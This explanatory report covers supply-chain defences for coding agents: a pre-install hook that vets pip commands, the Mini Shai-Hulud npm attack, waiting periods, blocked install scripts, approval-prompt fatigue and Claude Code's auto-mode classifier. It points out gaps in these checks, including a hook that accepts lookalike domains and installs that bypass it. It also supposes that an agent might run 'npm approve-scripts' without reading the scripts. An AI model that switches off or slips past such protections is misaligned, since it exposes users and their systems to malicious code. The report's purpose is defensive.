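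All three agents in the study (Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code) ran the same open model, Qwen3.6, so the results may not apply to the stronger models that Codex and Claude Code normally use. The study also tested only code the agents wrote. An agent that fails to reuse its own fix for a database query might well fail to apply a warning about installers too, but nobody has tested that.

### A check before installation

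Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a program of about 400 lines that checks packages for the agent. It is a hook, which means that Claude Code runs it automatically before certain actions. Suppose the agent proposes this command:

`pip install tdqm requests==2.30.0 --extra-index-url https://packages.example/simple`

1. Claude Code passes the command to the hook before the shell runs it. The hook ignores commands that don't install packages with pip.
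2. The hook compares each name with a list of popular packages, looking for a single wrong letter, two swapped letters or a different hyphen or dot. It flags `tdqm`, which is `tqdm` with two letters swapped. It would also flag a name that is missing from PyPI or first appeared there less than 30 days ago.
3. It compares the download source with a short list of trusted addresses and flags `packages.example`. If the command used a dependency list, the hook would open the file and look for sources there too. It also flags commands that point pip to a different settings file.
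4. It looks up each stated version in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities. It flags `requests` 2.30.0, which has a known vulnerability that a later release fixes.
5. Any warning blocks the command. The hook sends the warnings to the agent, which can correct the command or ask the user.

The hook caught ten of the eleven dangers that Bagmar and Saraf tested it on, including the vulnerable version that agents had almost always installed when nobody told them to check. It missed a package suggested by an error message, because that package exists on PyPI and the command doesn't show where the agent got the name. The agents had refused that package every time, so the hook and the model partly make up for each other's weaknesses. However, Bagmar and Saraf designed the hook for these dangers, so the test doesn't show how well it would handle others.

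The hook's name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, including `tomli`, which differs by one letter from `toml`. At that rate, a command that installs 20 popular packages would have about a 10% chance of a false alarm. Legitimate extra sources are a bigger problem. Bagmar and Saraf found the download address for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, in over 10,000 dependency lists. The hook doesn't trust that address, so it would block all of those installations until someone added it.

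The source check in the published outline is also flawed because it accepts any address that contains a trusted name. For example, `https://pypi.org.example.com/simple` would pass even though it belongs to a different site. A finished product would need to compare the whole site name.

Some installations bypass the hook. The command `uv sync` installs everything a project lists without naming any packages, so the hook has nothing to check. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that a finished version of the hook should examine every package about to be installed.

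A hijacked release of a genuine package would pass all seven of the hook's checks until someone reported it. Its name and source would be correct, and the age check uses only the date the package first appeared. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for using language models, and people downloaded them over 119,000 times in less than three hours.

### Valid provenance on a malicious release

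In May 2026, an attack on npm called Mini Shai-Hulud showed that a malicious release can have valid provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the project behind a widely used provenance standard, explains how the attack worked against TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries.

The attacker opened a pull request, and one of TanStack's automated workflows ran the pull request's code with the project's own access. That code planted malicious files in a storage area that the release process later used. When the release process ran, the planted code copied a temporary credential from the computer's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages in all. Grafana Labs confirms in its *post incident review for tanstack npm supply chain ransom incident* that the attack reached it on May 11.

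The malicious packages had valid signatures and provenance that named the right project and release process. An agent that checked this evidence would have had more reason to trust the packages. A rule that rejects releases with weaker evidence than earlier ones would not have helped either, because the evidence was just as strong.

Some coverage, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, reported that the packages met SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA disputes this, because Level 3 requires a build system to stop one build from tampering with another or reaching the signing credentials, which would have prevented this attack. Ordinary npm provenance meets only Level 2. It still helps against impostors, because someone who publishes a lookalike package can't produce provenance from the real project.

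### Waiting periods and blocked scripts

A simpler defence is to have the package manager ignore any version published in the last day or week, which gives security companies time to find malicious ones. According to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*, the npm registry usually removes malicious versions within hours. Amazon Web Services lists several recent attacks and states that a one-day wait would have blocked all of them, including some with valid provenance. Such a list is bound to favour waiting, because it can't include attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

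Package managers can also refuse to run packages' install scripts. Several made one or both of these protections the default in 2026.

| Tool | Scripts supplied by packages | Wait for new releases |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Off unless the project allows them | Optional |
| pnpm 11 | Off unless the project allows them | One day |
| pip 26.1 | Can run when installing from source | Optional |
| Cargo, from Rust 1.100 | Run when the project is built | Optional |
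| Dependabot | Not applicable | Three days |

npm's change is probably the most important, given how many developers use it. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the release of npm 12 in July. Besides blocking scripts, it no longer installs dependencies from Git repositories or other web addresses unless the user allows it. These defaults would have blocked one route in the TanStack attack, in which the packages pulled in a further dependency from a Git repository and ran its script during installation.

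pnpm made its one-day wait the default in version 11 (Kochan, *pnpm 11.0*). Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days by default (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). In October, *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) reported that Cargo's wait would be optional. Willison lists optional waits in several other tools, including Yarn, Bun and Deno.

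These defaults protect agents as well as people, because both use the same package managers. They work in any harness, whatever the model learned. But an agent may be able to switch them off. Blocking scripts can break a project whose packages need them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) tells developers to approve the packages they trust with `npm approve-scripts`. An agent told to get the project working could run that command without reading the scripts. No one seems to have tested how often agents do this.

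Waiting has drawbacks too. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company-wide seven-day wait that blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. All the ones Jurković looked at were normal releases. A wait can also delay an urgent security fix, so Dependabot exempts security updates, and pnpm's repair command exempts the patched versions it selects.

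Waiting does not stop every attack, either. Socket, a security company, reports that critics object that attackers can wait too. A malicious package can sit unnoticed in a registry until it is old enough to install. In Hertz's test of packages named on company websites, a one-day wait would have blocked the first installation, which came within minutes, but not installations later that week. Waiting also does not prevent the installation of old versions with known vulnerabilities.

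### Whether people keep safer defaults

It is unclear whether the new defaults have changed what developers do. GitHub's announcements include no figures on how many projects approved scripts or how carefully anyone reviewed those scripts. Fewer infections would not show that developers had become more careful, because a default can protect people who never think about it.

The closest evidence comes from coding agents that ask permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything, such as one permitting any Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Many people evidently loosen a safe default when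 it keeps interrupting them. A package manager interrupts much less often, so people may be more likely to keep its defaults.

### Approval by routine

People who keep the prompts switched on approve 97% of them. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have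 made them more careful. Even so, such a low rejection rate makes it hard to rely on approval prompts as the main safeguard.

In Shan's experiment, where a script approved every command, agents did not check more when they had to ask for approval. Anthropic's results suggest that users also approve commands almost automatically for much of a long session.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the prompts with an automatic classifier, called auto mode, as the default for new sessions on most subscription plans. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and this rate did not fall in longer sessions. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and it did not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones.

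The classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so it may not flag an ordinary command to install a misspelt or outdated package. Anthropic published no separate results for package installations. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Isolated environments

The remaining option is to let the agent run unvetted code in a sandbox, where it can reach only the files and network addresses that the user has allowed. A malicious installer would then find few passwords to steal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability. An agent that installs packages needs access to at least a registry, and the sandbox protects users less as they grant more access.

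A sandbox also protects only the machine the agent is working on. If the agent adds a malicious package to a project, the package will run again on the computer of every developer who installs the project, and perhaps on the company's servers.
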